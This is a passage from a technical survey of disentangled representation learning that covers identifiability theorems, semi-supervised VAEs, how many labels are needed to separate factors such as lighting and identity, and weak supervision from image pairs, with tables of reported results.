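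The position of a ball on a rectangular field illustrates the second case. We could describe it by its distance along each side, or by its distance and angle from the centre. In both descriptions, changing the two factors moves the ball in perpendicular directions. But every distance along one side can occur with every distance along the other, whereas the largest distances from the centre occur only at angles that point towards the corners. The assumption therefore favours the first description.

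The result doesn't contradict Locatello and colleagues, since assuming perpendicular effects is an inductive bias of the kind they said was necessary. It identifies the factors only up to their order and scale, so a person still has to find out which variable represents the lighting.

To test the theory, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows on artificial data that satisfied its assumptions and had three, six or nine factors. Models without a penalty for non-perpendicular effects consistently failed to recover the factors. With the penalty, recovery improved greatly and was often nearly perfect, even when the factors were dependent. They say that enforcing the condition efficiently on high-dimensional data remains an open problem.

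Most of these assumptions can't be checked on unlabelled photographs:

- **Perpendicular effects.** Measuring them requires changing one true factor at a time, which a renderer can do but a collection of photographs usually can't. Simon and colleagues say the condition isn't meant as an empirical property to verify. They treat it as part of the definition of a meaningful factor. On that view, lamp height and smile width don't both count as factors if their effects overlap on the cheeks, although a person would name them both.
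- **The comparison between models.** This concerns every pair of models in the class that fit the data, so no data set can confirm it.
- **All combinations possible.** Labels could reveal missing combinations, but without them we don't know what to count. Simon and colleagues admit that real data may not include every combination, for example of altitude and temperature.
- **Independence and non-Gaussian factors.** These are properties of hidden variables, so checking them also requires labels.
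- **Invertibility.** Familiarity with the data can sometimes rule this out. In dSprites, for example, a square looks the same after a 90-degree turn.

### Plain autoencoders followed by ICA

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that earlier work often combined. A code is statistically identifiable if training the model again gives the same code, up to a simple change such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if the code also matches the true factors. A method that produces the same wrong code every time has only the first property.

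They allow both properties to hold approximately. Their main condition is that the decoder roughly preserves distances, so that a small step in the code changes the output by between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L times its length. If the model's outputs are the same in every run, the codes from two runs then agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). The error is zero if the decoder preserves distances exactly, but the bound loosens quickly, with the square root already at 0.46 when L = 0.1.

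ICA can then remove most of the remaining rotation. A mixture of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA rotates the code until its variables are as non-Gaussian as possible. It cannot separate two Gaussian variables, because every rotation of them looks the same.

To conclude that the result matches the true factors, Nelson and colleagues also assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the process generating the images is smooth, invertible and roughly distance-preserving, and that the autoencoder reconstructs every image perfectly. They show that simple images can satisfy the distance condition. Moving a white square slightly to the right changes the same number of pixels wherever the square starts. Larger squares change more pixels when they move, so varying the size as well stretches distances, but only by a limited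 amount if the factors' ranges are limited.

They trained ordinary autoencoders on four data sets, varying only the weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, and applied ICA to the codes. The table gives averages over the data sets. Modularity measures whether each latent variable encodes a single factor, and compactness measures whether each factor is encoded in a single variable. Explicitness measures whether the code captures all the information about the factors.

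| Model | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Autoencoder + ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

A rotation after training was thus enough to match or beat specialised methods on two of the three measures. But the comparison used labels to choose the best version of each model, so it doesn't show how well the method would work without them. The advantage was largest on artificial scenes. On photographs of a real robot arm, the autoencoder with ICA had a modularity of 0.44, below β-TCVAE's 0.51.

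Nelson and colleagues also tried ICA on a large model trained on microscope images of cells. Such images vary both with the biology of the cells and with irrelevant differences between experiments. A classifier had to detect, in images from laboratory plates it hadn't seen, whether the researchers had disabled a particular gene. For the gene MTOR, the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, rose from 0.663 with the original codes to 0.690 after rescaling them and 0.705 after ICA. A random rotation of the rescaled codes gave 0.679, so the choice of rotation mattered. The gains are small, but they are an example of the practical benefit that Locatello and colleagues had looked for. They don't establish that ICA found the true factors, because those are unknown for these images.

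Some of the conditions in this approach are easier to check than those of Simon and colleagues. Anyone can measure the reconstruction error, or train a model twice and compare the codes. When Nelson and colleagues compared pairs of existing models, unsupervised ICA achieved 25% to 59% of the improvement that the best possible rotation would give. They say the distance condition on the decoder is difficult to test, although they could control it in small networks. Checking whether the process that generated the images meets the same condition, or whether the true factors are independent, would require knowing the factors.

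### Replacing the bell curve with several clusters

The rotation example depends on the symmetry of the Gaussian prior. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) removes this symmetry by using a mixture of several Gaussian clusters. If the clusters have different weights and their centres are in general position, no rotation, stretch or shift maps the mixture onto itself.

Wu's proof covers decoders that divide the code space into regions and apply a different linear formula, plus a constant, in each, as many common neural networks do. The mixture must have no symmetries, and the decoder must meet two conditions. No two combinations of a cluster and a region may produce the same Gaussian in the data, and every region's formula must have some boundary in the data where it alone starts or stops applying. The data then determine the decoder and the distribution of the codes up to a single linear change of variables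 and a shift.

A linear change can still mix lighting with expression. To rule out all linear changes except reordering, rescaling and shifting, Wu needs further conditions, chiefly that the latent variables are independent within each cluster.

Researchers can check Wu's conditions on a trained model by examining its clusters and sampling the boundaries between its regions. These checks show whether the model belongs to the right class, but not whether the process that produced the photographs does. Wu leaves that question to knowledge of the subject.

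A model can also satisfy the conditions so narrowly that the proof has little practical use. In a one-dimensional example, distinguishing the true decoder from a competitor took 29 samples when the mixture was far from symmetric and 29,211 when it was nearly symmetric. The proof also requires the code to have as many numbers as the observation, so it doesn't cover a model that compresses a face image with thousands of pixels into ten latent variables.

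## 2019–2021: How many labels are enough

The impossibility theorem covers learning from images alone, so it doesn't apply when some images are labeled with their factor values. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) measured how few labeled images are enough. They trained 52,080 models, which they estimate would take more than eight years on a single graphics processor.

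They used four data sets: dSprites, Shapes3D, a set of car images called Cars3D and a set of toy images called SmallNORB. In each, either 100 or 1,000 images had labels. A hundred images is 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D. The labels came in four qualities, to imitate an annotator working quickly:

- **Perfect** labels give the exact value of every factor.
- **Binned** labels also cover every factor, but with at most five values each, so a lamp angle might become "far left" or "centre".
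- **Noisy** labels have a 10% chance of being random, separately for each value.
- **Partial** labels are exact but cover only two factors, drawn at random.

### Choosing among models with 100 labels

The simplest way to use labels is to train models without them, then use them to pick the best one. The earlier study of 12,600 models had found that results depend heavily on the random seed and that no label-free measure could be used to identify the good runs. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained batches of 36 unsupervised models, with six regularisation strengths and six seeds, and computed each model's disentanglement scores from the labelled images. They did this with four methods (β-VAE, β-TCVAE, FactorVAE and DIP-VAE-I) and five draws of the labelled images, for a total of 23,040 models.

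The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores need specially generated images, which an annotator can't supply, so the choice was between the MIG, DCI disentanglement and SAP. Researchers often compute these from 10,000 labelled images. Even with 100, the MIG and DCI disentanglement ranked the models in much the same order as most of the scores from a separate test set of 10,000. Modularity was the exception. SAP did worse because computing it requires training a classifier for each latent variable, and one factor in Cars3D, the type of car, has 183 values.

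Binning the labels did no apparent harm and even helped SAP, since five classes are easier to learn than 183. Noise made little difference. Labelling only two factors weakened the agreement more than the other imperfections did, though the agreement remained high. Locatello and colleagues advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely.

### Adding the labels to training

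The other option is to train on the labels. Locatello and colleagues added a supervised term to each method, so that training maximises

ELBO − β R_u − γ R_s

where R_u is the method's own penalty, such as total correlation, and R_s is the new term:

R_s = −Σ [vᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − vᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)], with pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−rᵢ))

Here vᵢ is the true value of factor i, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and rᵢ is the encoder's mean for latent variable i. The sum runs over the factors, and the average runs over the labelled images only. If the lamp can stand anywhere from 0 to 180 degrees, a lamp at 45 degrees has v = 0.25. The loss for that factor is lowest, at 0.56, when r = −1.10, because p is then also 0.25. At r = 1.10, the loss rises to 1.11.

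This is the formula for a yes-or-no label, although v isn't a probability. Locatello and colleagues used it because it worked much better than the squared difference between p and v. The term rules out the rotated codes of the impossibility theorem because the first latent variable has to follow the lamp's values in order.

Models were trained on 90% of the labelled images, and the other 10% were used to choose among the 36 models in each batch. With 100 labels, that left ten images for making the choice. Even so, training with labels produced the best model in 70.5% of trials, each of which compared all the approaches on a randomly chosen score and data set. The figure was 64.8% with binned labels and 67.5% with noisy ones. These win rates don't measure the size of the improvement.

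A network trained on the labelled images alone, with no decoder, did worse than the models that also used unlabelled images. As Locatello and colleagues increased γ, the labels also brought each latent variable closer to sharing information with only one factor, which the unsupervised penalties had not done.

### When only two factors have labels

With partial labels, training on 100 labelled images no longer had an advantage over using the same labels to choose a model, and did better in only 50.0% of trials. With 1,000 labelled images, training did better in 62.6%.

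The results for the separate methods are even less favourable. The table shows how often training with labels beat choosing by the MIG, which was a better guide than SAP. For the last column, Locatello and colleagues scrambled the order of each factor's values before training and compared the result with choosing by intact labels. Each figure has a standard deviation of 3 to 5 percentage points.

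| Method | All factors, 100 labels | Two factors, 100 | Two factors, 1,000 | All factors scrambled, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 53.9% | 34.1% | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| FactorVAE | 64.5% | 46.4% | 63.7% | 39.5% |
| β-TCVAE | 58.5% | 37.0% | 68.8% | 34.4% |
| DIP-VAE-I | 64.9% | 48.4% | 61.6% | 30.5% |

With 100 images labelled for two factors, using the labels to choose among trained models worked better than using them in training under all four methods, though for FactorVAE and DIP-VAE-I the lead is within one standard deviation. A plausible reason is that the supervised term then acts on only two of the ten latent variables, leaving the rest to the unsupervised penalty. Choosing selects a whole model, and a model that separates the two labelled factors has often separated the others as well.

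Scrambling the labels, like jumbling the lamp positions in the earlier example, removes the order of their values. The disentanglement scores fell when the labels were scrambled, even though none of the scores take order into account. So part of the benefit of training with labels comes from that order, and labels may help less with factors that have no natural order, such as identity.

The two-factor result matters most for photographs, because nobody has a complete list of the ways photographs of faces differ. An annotator can record the person and the lamp angle, but hair, age, make-up, background and camera also vary. Perfect labels in this study require knowing all the factors in advance, which is possible for dSprites because a program drew the images. The study's result for 100 perfect labels therefore shows how many images need complete labels when such a list exists.

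M2 addresses a different problem. It is trained with labels for the digit but not for slant or stroke width, and it succeeds if it separates the digit from everything else, even if slant and width remain mixed. Locatello and colleagues draw this distinction and say it isn't clear how to adapt the existing scores to M2's problem. Suppose a face model isolates identity perfectly but mixes lighting and expression evenly in two other variables. The gap is 1 for identity and 0 for the other two factors, so the MIG is 0.33, which looks like a failure even though the model isolated the only factor it had labels for.

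The partial labels are closer to M2's situation, but the study still scored the separation of all the factors together. It gives no separate results for the two labelled factors, which the model may have learned well.

### Giving the decoder the true label

The supervised term trains only the encoder. In *An Improved Semi-Supervised VAE for Learning Disentangled Representations*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2020) extended the method to the decoder with what they call label replacement. The code has a part y for the labelled factors and a part z for the rest. When an image has labels, the decoder rebuilds it a second time from the true y in place of the encoder's estimate. The added loss is

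L_rep = −E[log p(x|y, z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

M2 already used a similar loss. For a labelled image, M2's decoder also receives the annotator's label, and apart from a constant the two losses differ only in that M2's encoder receives y when it computes z. Nie and colleagues added the total-correlation penalties and applied the loss to codes in which every known factor has its own variable.

They tested label replacement on dSprites, Shapes3D and Isaac3D, a rendered collection with nine factors, and repeated each experiment six times. It raised the MIG in most cases, brought the encoder's estimates closer to the true values, and made results vary less between runs. In one Shapes3D traversal, the model without label replacement changed the object's shape when the colour label changed. The model with label replacement changed the colour, but still got the wall colour wrong in some images.

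Nie and colleagues used labels for 1% to 2.5% of images, which they describe as very limited supervision. But 1% of dSprites is about 7,400 images and 1% of Shapes3D is 4,800, so even their smallest labelled sets were dozens of times larger than the 100 images of the earlier study. They also used labels for all the known factors. They trained on CelebA photographs too, but show only example images for that dataset.

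### A separate continuous code for each label

In M2, a yes-or-no label for smiling leaves the width of the smile and the creases around the eyes in z, along with the hair and the background. In *Capturing Label Characteristics in VAEs*, Joy, Schmon and colleagues (2020) argue that this defeats the purpose of labelling. A user can switch the smile on or off but can't make it slightly broader, and can't generate different smiles without also changing everything else in z.

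Their characteristic-capturing VAE (CCVAE) keeps the labels out of the decoder's input. The code contains a small continuous part for each label, such as z_smile or z_glasses, and a residual part for the rest. Three features connect the labels to the code:

- A classifier predicts each label from that label's own part of the code and nothing else.
- Each part has a prior that depends on its label, so there is one distribution of z_smile for smiling faces and another for the rest.
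- The decoder rebuilds the image from the continuous code, so z_smile has to carry whatever about the smile is useful for drawing it.

For a labelled image, training maximises

E[w log( p(x|z) p(z|y) / (q(y|z_c) q(z|x)) )] + log q(y|x) + log p(y), with w = q(y|z_c) / q(y|x)

where z_c stands for all the label-specific parts together, and the average is over codes that the encoder draws for the image. The weight w works like the importance weights of Siddharth and colleagues.

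The second term, log q(y|x), is a classification loss. Kingma and colleagues had to add a classification loss to M2 separately, but in the CCVAE it follows from the derivation because the image and the label are always connected through the unobserved variable z_c. Joy and colleagues found that increasing its weight made little difference to accuracy.

To make a face smile, a user draws a new z_smile from the prior for smiling faces and keeps the rest of the code fixed. Repeated draws give different smiles. Joy and colleagues did this for several labels and mapped which pixels varied. The changes were mostly where they should be, with some movement along the jaw for smiles. The necktie code also controlled whether the person wore a shirt or had a bare neck.

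They compared the CCVAE with M2, DIVA and MVAE on CelebA, using 18 of the 40 attributes. DIVA, which they modified for the task, has a structure similar to the CCVAE's, and MVAE treats the labels as a second kind of data alongside the images. They moved the label-specific codes from one photograph to another and used a separately trained classifier to check the attributes. The table gives the average change in the classifier's log-probabilities, so lower is better.

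| Model | 0.4% of images labelled | 6% | 20% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCVAE | 1.177 | 0.890 | 0.790 | 0.758 |
| M2 | 2.118 | 1.194 | 1.179 | 1.143 |
| DIVA (modified) | 1.489 | 0.976 | 0.996 | 0.941 |
| MVAE | 2.114 | 2.113 | 2.088 | 2.121 |

With 0.4% of the labels, the CCVAE transferred attributes about as well as M2 did with 20%. M2 improved very little beyond 6%, which suggests that the form of its labelled code limited it more than the number of labels did. The two models were much closer at predicting the attributes. With 0.4% of the labels, the CCVAE was right 83.2% of the time and M2 79.4%, and both reached 86.2% with 6%. On chest X-rays, the CCVAE again transferred the labelled conditions better than M2, but its score changed little with the number of labels, from 1.142 with 0.4% to 1.084 with all of them.

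Like all swap tests, the transfer test is limited because it measures what the decoder draws, not what each part of the code contains. The smile classifier receives only z_smile, but the encoder can still store the smile in the residual code too. As in M2, only the prior discourages this, and Joy and colleagues report no probe of the residual code. The labels also don't determine what each direction within z_smile means. A user knows that z_smile is about smiling, but has to traverse a given direction to find out whether it widens the mouth or moves the jaw.

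### How large the residual code should be

A model can leave its labelled code unused if the residual code is large enough to encode everything. Gordon Rodríguez (2021), in *On Disentanglement and Mutual Information in Semi-Supervised Variational Auto-Encoders*, tested this on Yale B with the face model of Siddharth and colleagues. The lighting label was a single angle, and 15% of the labels were available. He trained the model with a residual code z of 20, 10 and 2 dimensions, using 16 random starting points for each size.

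Siddharth and colleagues had shown no edited faces from their partially labelled model. In later edits with 20 residual dimensions, changing the identity variable changed the person, but changing the lighting variable failed to relight the face. Gordon Rodríguez explains that the encoder can learn to predict the lighting label while the decoder takes the lighting from z, because nothing requires the decoder to use the lighting variable.

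He also tried an InfoGAN-style remedy. The model draws a random code, generates a face from it, then encodes that face and has to recover the original lighting value. The table gives the errors on held-out images and the weight of this extra term where he used it.

| Model | Identity error | Lighting error | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 residual dimensions | 3.5% | 17.6% | 0.70% |
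| 10 residual dimensions | 3.3% | 17.0% | 0.74% |
| 2 residual dimensions | 3.2% | 11.9% (±8.7) | 1.05% |
| 20, extra term with weight 1 | 6.5% | 7.2% | 0.82% |
| 20, extra term with weight 10 | 8.2% | 7.5% | 5.82% |
| 20, all images labelled | 1.9% | 3.1% | 0.59% |

With two residual dimensions, the edited faces were about as good as those of the fully labelled model for both identity and lighting, but the reconstruction error was 50% higher than with 20 dimensions. The extra term produced the lowest lighting errors of any partially labelled model, but the edited faces hardly improved. The lighting error is therefore a poor measure of whether the lighting variable controls the light. The encoder and decoder may have learned to represent the lighting value as a faint trace in the generated image that doesn't look like a change of light.

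Two residual dimensions were probably enough for Yale B because the faces look straight ahead, and identity and lighting account for most of the differences between images. A CelebA model with two residual dimensions would lose the hair, pose and background.

Nie and colleagues found the opposite on dSprites. They tried a residual code z with 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50 dimensions, and from 5 upwards a larger code always gave better separation. They concluded that a large z doesn't draw information away from y. But their labels covered every factor in dSprites, so there were no unlabelled factors for z to represent. They left that case to later work.

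Label replacement alone doesn't resolve the disagreement, because Gordon Rodríguez's objective also gives the decoder the true label whenever there is one. However, his model had labels for roughly 250 images, while the other study's model had more than 7,000 and also included a total-correlation penalty. Neither study varied these conditions separately. The Yale B result is more relevant to a model with unlabelled factors, and it implies that the size of z needs tuning against edited images.

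### Label efficiency in 2025 and 2026

Newer work has reduced the number of labels needed to identify which factor each variable represents when the code already separates the factors. It hasn't overturned the two-factor result, because it mostly starts from a separated code or from labels for every factor of interest.

Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) give the clearest numbers in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*. They assume that another method has already recovered the true factors, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. Labels are then needed to identify which variable represents the lamp and how its values convert to degrees. For each named factor, a regression predicts the label from all the latent variables, with a penalty that favours using only one. A final step assigns each factor a different variable.

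Fokkema and colleagues prove that the number of labels this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. By their formula, with the simplest kind of regression and a 5% chance of error, going from 10 variables to 100 increases the number of labels needed by about 40%. The proof applies only when the variables are nearly uncorrelated, with correlations below about 0.07, although the method also worked in experiments with stronger correlations.

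In a test on rendered 3D scenes, the method matched 34% of the variables to the wrong factor with 20 labels, 3% with 100 and none with 1,000. Estimating the factors' values was harder. The regression explained on average 38% of the variance in the true factors with 100 labels and 44% with 10,000.

The quality of the code mattered more than the number of labels. On simulated time series with ten factors, 20 labels were enough to match every variable of one model correctly and explain 72% of the variance. For a second model, whose code separated the factors less well, 10,000 labels also gave a perfect match but explained only 28% of the variance.

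*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) drops the assumption that each factor has a single variable. Its procedure swaps groups of latent variables between examples and uses a trained classifier to identify which factor changed. This replaces manual inspection, and it improved one existing model's score from 0.67 to 0.71 on a test of generating new values for chosen factors.

Better unsupervised codes also help a little when labels are scarce. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) trained classifiers to predict the factors of Shapes3D from its codes. Classifiers trained on 100 labels were 89.0% as accurate as those trained on 10,000, compared with 86.3% for the best earlier method. These ratios don't show how accurate the classifiers were with either method.

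Other recent work uses concept bottleneck models, which predict named properties of an image, called concepts, and then classify the image from those predictions. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) trained one with concept labels on 5% to 50% of the images. The model's classification accuracy stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the fully labelled model's, but its concept predictions kept improving as the labels increased. A model can therefore classify well with few concept labels but need many more to predict the concepts reliably.

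The largest change may be the source of the labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes its concept labels from CLIP, a model that compares images with text, instead of from people, which makes it easy to label many factors on every image. But the labels are noisy, and the robustness that Locatello and colleagues found was to random errors. If CLIP regularly labels bright cheeks as smiles, the errors are systematic, and a latent variable trained on them will learn cheek brightness.

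## 2017–2026: What labels and comparisons can be proved to fix

Labels for one factor do not determine how a model encodes the others. Suppose every MNIST image is labeled with its digit, and a model with M2's structure has learned an ideal code. The label y gives the digit, and the residual code has two variables with independent standard normal priors. For every digit, z₁ is the slant and z₂ is the stroke thickness.

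We can build a rival model by rotating the code by 90 degrees for sevens only. A seven with the code (z₁, z₂) gets the code (−z₂, z₁), and the decoder reverses the rotation whenever the label is 7. The labels y are the same in both models. Each image also has the same probability in both, because the rotation leaves the normal distribution unchanged and the decoder reverses the rotation. The residual code is still independent of the digit, because it has the same distribution for sevens as for every other digit.

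But the first coordinate now means slant for a three and thickness for a seven. A thin, steeply slanted seven, with a slant of 1.5 and a thickness of −0.5, now has the code (0.5, 1.5). If we keep this code and change the label to 3, the decoder draws a thick, nearly upright three.

The VAE encoder's preference for some rotations over others doesn't help here. It can penalize a 45-degree rotation, which correlates the encoder's errors, but a 90-degree rotation only swaps the axes and flips a sign. A class-conditional adversary doesn't help either, since the thick, upright three looks like a real three. A probe would not detect the digit in the residual code.

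In *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017) trained on pairs of images that show the same car from different, unknown viewpoints. Such pairs fix the code for the car. If both images must get the same car code, it can't depend on the viewpoint, and if the decoder must rebuild every image, different cars need different codes. The pairs don't fix the viewpoint code, a problem the paper calls the reference ambiguity. A model could record the angle as it is for one car and mirror it for another, so that copying the viewpoint code between them would turn the car the wrong way.

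They state that this can happen whenever two viewpoints are equally probable. The formula in their proof gives both viewpoints the same code, which would make reconstruction impossible, but swapping the two viewpoints with each other for half of the cars repairs the argument.

In their experiments, the ambiguity didn't appear on MNIST or on about 3,000 rendered car models with white backgrounds. When they put photographs behind the same cars, most viewpoints still transferred correctly, but some didn't. The pairs didn't require a shared meaning, so something about the networks and the simpler images must have favoured one.

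A label also doesn't determine what else its own part of the code contains. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) proves this with a simple construction. Given any network that computes a code h(x) and predicts a label from it, we can append some other quantity q(x), such as the lamp angle, to the code and have the predictor ignore it. Every prediction stays the same, but the code now reveals the lamp angle. So accurate predictions of identity can't show that an identity code contains only identity.

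### A prior that depends on something observed

One way to fix the unlabelled factors is to find an observed variable that changes their distribution. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, call this variable u. It could be a class label, a time or the source of an image. Their identifiable VAE (iVAE) replaces the fixed prior p(z) with p(z|u) and maximises

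E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x, u) ‖ p(z|u))

The encoder and the prior receive u, but the decoder doesn't, so it can't apply a different rotation for each value of u, as the decoder in the example does for sevens.

The latent variables must be independent once u is known, and each must have a distribution of the form

p(zᵢ|u) ∝ Qᵢ(zᵢ) exp[Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)]

with k terms in the sum. A normal distribution whose mean μ and variance σ² both depend on u has k = 2. Its two functions T are z and z², with weights λ of μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). For n latent variables, the main theorem has four conditions:

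- Different codes never produce the same image, apart from noise.
- The noise is independent of the code and has a characteristic function that is almost never zero, as with normal noise.
- The functions T are differentiable almost everywhere, and none is a linear combination of the others.
- There are nk + 1 values of u whose weights λ differ from one another in nk independent directions.

Two normal variables with changing means and variances have nk = 4, so they need five values of u. Suppose the values are five groups of writers:

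| Group | Mean slant | Variance of slant | Mean thickness | Variance of thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Groups 2 to 5 each differ from group 1 in a different one of the four weights, so the condition holds. The changes in variance help rule out rotations of the code. In group 3, rotating the code by 45 degrees gives two variables with a correlation of −0.33, which the model doesn't allow. If only the means differed between groups, we could rotate the code and the means together without changing the data. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can't be resolved.

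The theorem alone recovers the functions T up to an invertible linear map and a shift, and the linear map could still mix the factors. When k is at least 2, extra smoothness conditions rule out this mixing. In the example of the writers, each recovered variable then equals slant or thickness, up to scale and shift, though the model doesn't determine which is which.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on artificial signals with five latent variables and 40 values of u. The recovered variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover them.

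A suitable u is harder to find for images. The digit can't serve as u for M2's residual code, because M2 gives that code the same prior for every digit, so the weights never change and the fourth condition fails. Identity has the same problem as a choice of u for lighting in Yale B. The dataset's 38 people are enough in number for up to 18 normal variables, but they all sat under the same lights. The photographer might be a better u in a collection where photographers light their subjects differently.

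Even then, the factors would have to be independent within each photographer's work. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) criticises the iVAE's prior as restrictive because it can't represent dependence between latent variables. If a photographer uses harsh light for serious faces and soft light for smiles, the factors aren't independent. Checking for this requires labels for both factors.

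The proof also covers only continuous observations. The published paper extended it to discrete ones, but Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in that part and withdrew the claim. Stored pixel values are discrete, so applying the theorem to digital images means treating those values as continuous.

The iVAE needs u for every image, including new ones. Mita, Filippone and Michiardi (2020), in *An Identifiable Double VAE For Disentangled Representations*, consider this impractical and propose a version for collections where only some images have u. They also learn the prior p(z|u) with a second VAE, and report better disentanglement scores than competing methods in most of their experiments on four data sets.

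### Pooling evidence over a group

Often we know only that certain images belong together. Bouchacourt, Tomioka and Nowozin (2017), in *Multi-Level Variational Autoencoder*, use such groups to separate, for example, identity from everything else. Their model, the ML-VAE, has one code s for the whole group and a residual code zᵢ for each image. For a group G, it maximises

Σ E[log p(xᵢ|s, zᵢ)] − Σ KL(q(zᵢ|xᵢ) ‖ p(zᵢ)) − KL(q(s|G) ‖ p(s))

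where both sums run over the images in the group. The penalty on s appears only once, however many images there are. If the group has ten photographs of Anna, storing her identity in the residual codes costs ten penalties, whereas storing it in s costs one. This gives the ML-VAE a stronger incentive against leakage than M2 has.

To compute s, the encoder estimates a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ² from each photograph, and the model multiplies the resulting normal distributions:

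1/σ_G² = Σ 1/σᵢ² and μ_G/σ_G² = Σ μᵢ/σᵢ²

Suppose a sharp photograph of Anna gives a mean of 1.0 with a variance of 0.1, and a blurred one gives a mean of 2.0 with a variance of 0.4. The combined mean is 1.2, closer to the estimate from the sharp photograph, and the combined variance is 0.08, lower than either. The model can also use a single photograph, so it can encode a person it has never seen.

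Bouchacourt and colleagues trained the ML-VAE on photographs of 48,880 celebrities and tested it on 25,000 others. Classifiers trained on s identified people about as well as those trained on an ordinary VAE's code, while the residual code was uninformative about identity. The classifiers using s became more accurate as the model combined more photographs of each person.

When the normal distributions were averaged instead of multiplied, swapping the residual code changed facial features, which suggests that averaging let identity leak into that code.

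The model learns whatever the members of a group share, which may be more than the intended factor. The celebrity photographs came from the top ten results of image searches. If most of the results for one actor come from the same premiere, the photographs also share a suit, hairstyle and lighting, which can end up in s.

Grouping has also been useful for data other than images. In *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped simulated fluid flows by viscosity without telling the model any group's viscosity. An encoder computed a single number from one flow, and a decoder used it to predict another flow from the same group. The number rose or fell steadily as viscosity increased.

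When Chen and colleagues kept the same grouping but trained the decoder to predict only one time step ahead, the code was nearly constant and no longer distinguished the viscosities. Most of the one-step error came from smooth regions that hardly depend on viscosity, so using the code could do little to reduce it.

### Labels give consistency but not restrictiveness

The rotated sevens show a general limit, which is that a labelled variable can be consistent without being restrictive. A variable is consistent if fixing it fixes its factor, and restrictive if changing it changes only that factor. In that model, the label y is consistent because the decoder always draws a seven when y is 7. It isn't restrictive, because changing y from 7 to 3 can also change the slant and thickness.

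Shu and colleagues proved which properties each kind of supervision guarantees in models that exactly reproduce the distribution of the images and their annotations. The table applies their results to a variable meant to represent lighting.

| Supervision | What the annotator provides | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The light's direction in each photograph | Consistency |
| Rank pairs | Which of two photographs has the higher lamp | Consistency |
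| Share pairs | Two photographs in which only the lighting is the same | Consistency |
| Change pairs | Two photographs in which only the lighting differs | Restrictiveness |

Labels therefore guarantee no more than rankings do, even though they also provide units. If fixing y always fixes the digit, then changing the residual code z can never change the digit, so z can affect only the residual factors. But Shu and colleagues prove that labels for a factor can't by themselves make its variable restrictive, so changing y may change the residual factors as well as the digit.

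Repairing the sevens would require pairs of different digits in the same handwriting. These pairs would make the residual code consistent with slant and thickness together, and the label would then have to be restrictive. But such pairs are rare, as are photographs of two people in exactly the same pose and light. They also wouldn't separate slant from thickness, because the residual code could still be rotated in the same way for all digits.

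Different kinds of supervision can be combined. Suppose only the lighting and pose change in one set of pairs, and only the lighting and expression change in another. Training on both guarantees that the variable for lighting is restrictive, because lighting is the only factor that changes in both sets. If the variables for all the factors are consistent, or if they are all restrictive, the whole code is disentangled.

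Shu and colleagues tested these predictions with GANs on Shapes3D, and the guaranteed property scored highly except in one of the six combinations of change pairs. They traced the exception to a training setting that had kept the GAN from matching the data.

Across 864 models, each trained for either consistency or restrictiveness on one factor, the two properties were strongly correlated. The supervision didn't guarantee this, so it must have come from the networks. Shu and colleagues suspect this correlation led many researchers, including Kingma and colleagues with M2, to believe labels are enough to disentangle a factor. It's still unclear why the correlation is so strong, or when it would fail.

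The theory also assumes that every factor can be recovered exactly from the image, which is often untrue of photographs. Sunglasses hide the eyes, for example, and a dark image may not show which way the lamp points.

### Pairs that share unknown factors

For all the pairs so far, someone has to know which factors the two items share. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) removed this requirement in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They had in mind a video of a robot arm, where some joints move between two frames and others don't, but nobody records which ones move.

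In their model, the process that generates the images draws values for all d factors and renders the first image. It then redraws k of the factors, keeps the rest and renders the second image. Their theorem assumes that k is known and always the same, but not which factors change. It also assumes that:

- the factors are independent and continuous, and redrawn values don't depend on the old ones;
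- the rendering is smooth and invertible;
- for every factor, there is some chance that two randomly chosen pairs have only that factor in common among the ones they keep.

With unlimited data, any model that satisfies these assumptions and matches the distribution of pairs recovers each factor separately, though the factors may be in a different order and each may be on a different scale that maps one-to-one to the original.

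To illustrate the last assumption, suppose the factors are identity, lighting and expression. If one pair keeps identity and lighting fixed, and another keeps identity and expression fixed, the only fixed factor they share is identity. But if lighting and expression always change together, no two pairs can share only lighting, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that lighting and expression can be separated.

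Pairs of images rule out the 45-degree rotation of lighting and expression, which single images can't. When only the expression changes, a separated code changes in one variable, while the rotated code changes in two. The rotated code therefore can't match the data if only one variable may change within a pair (k = 1).

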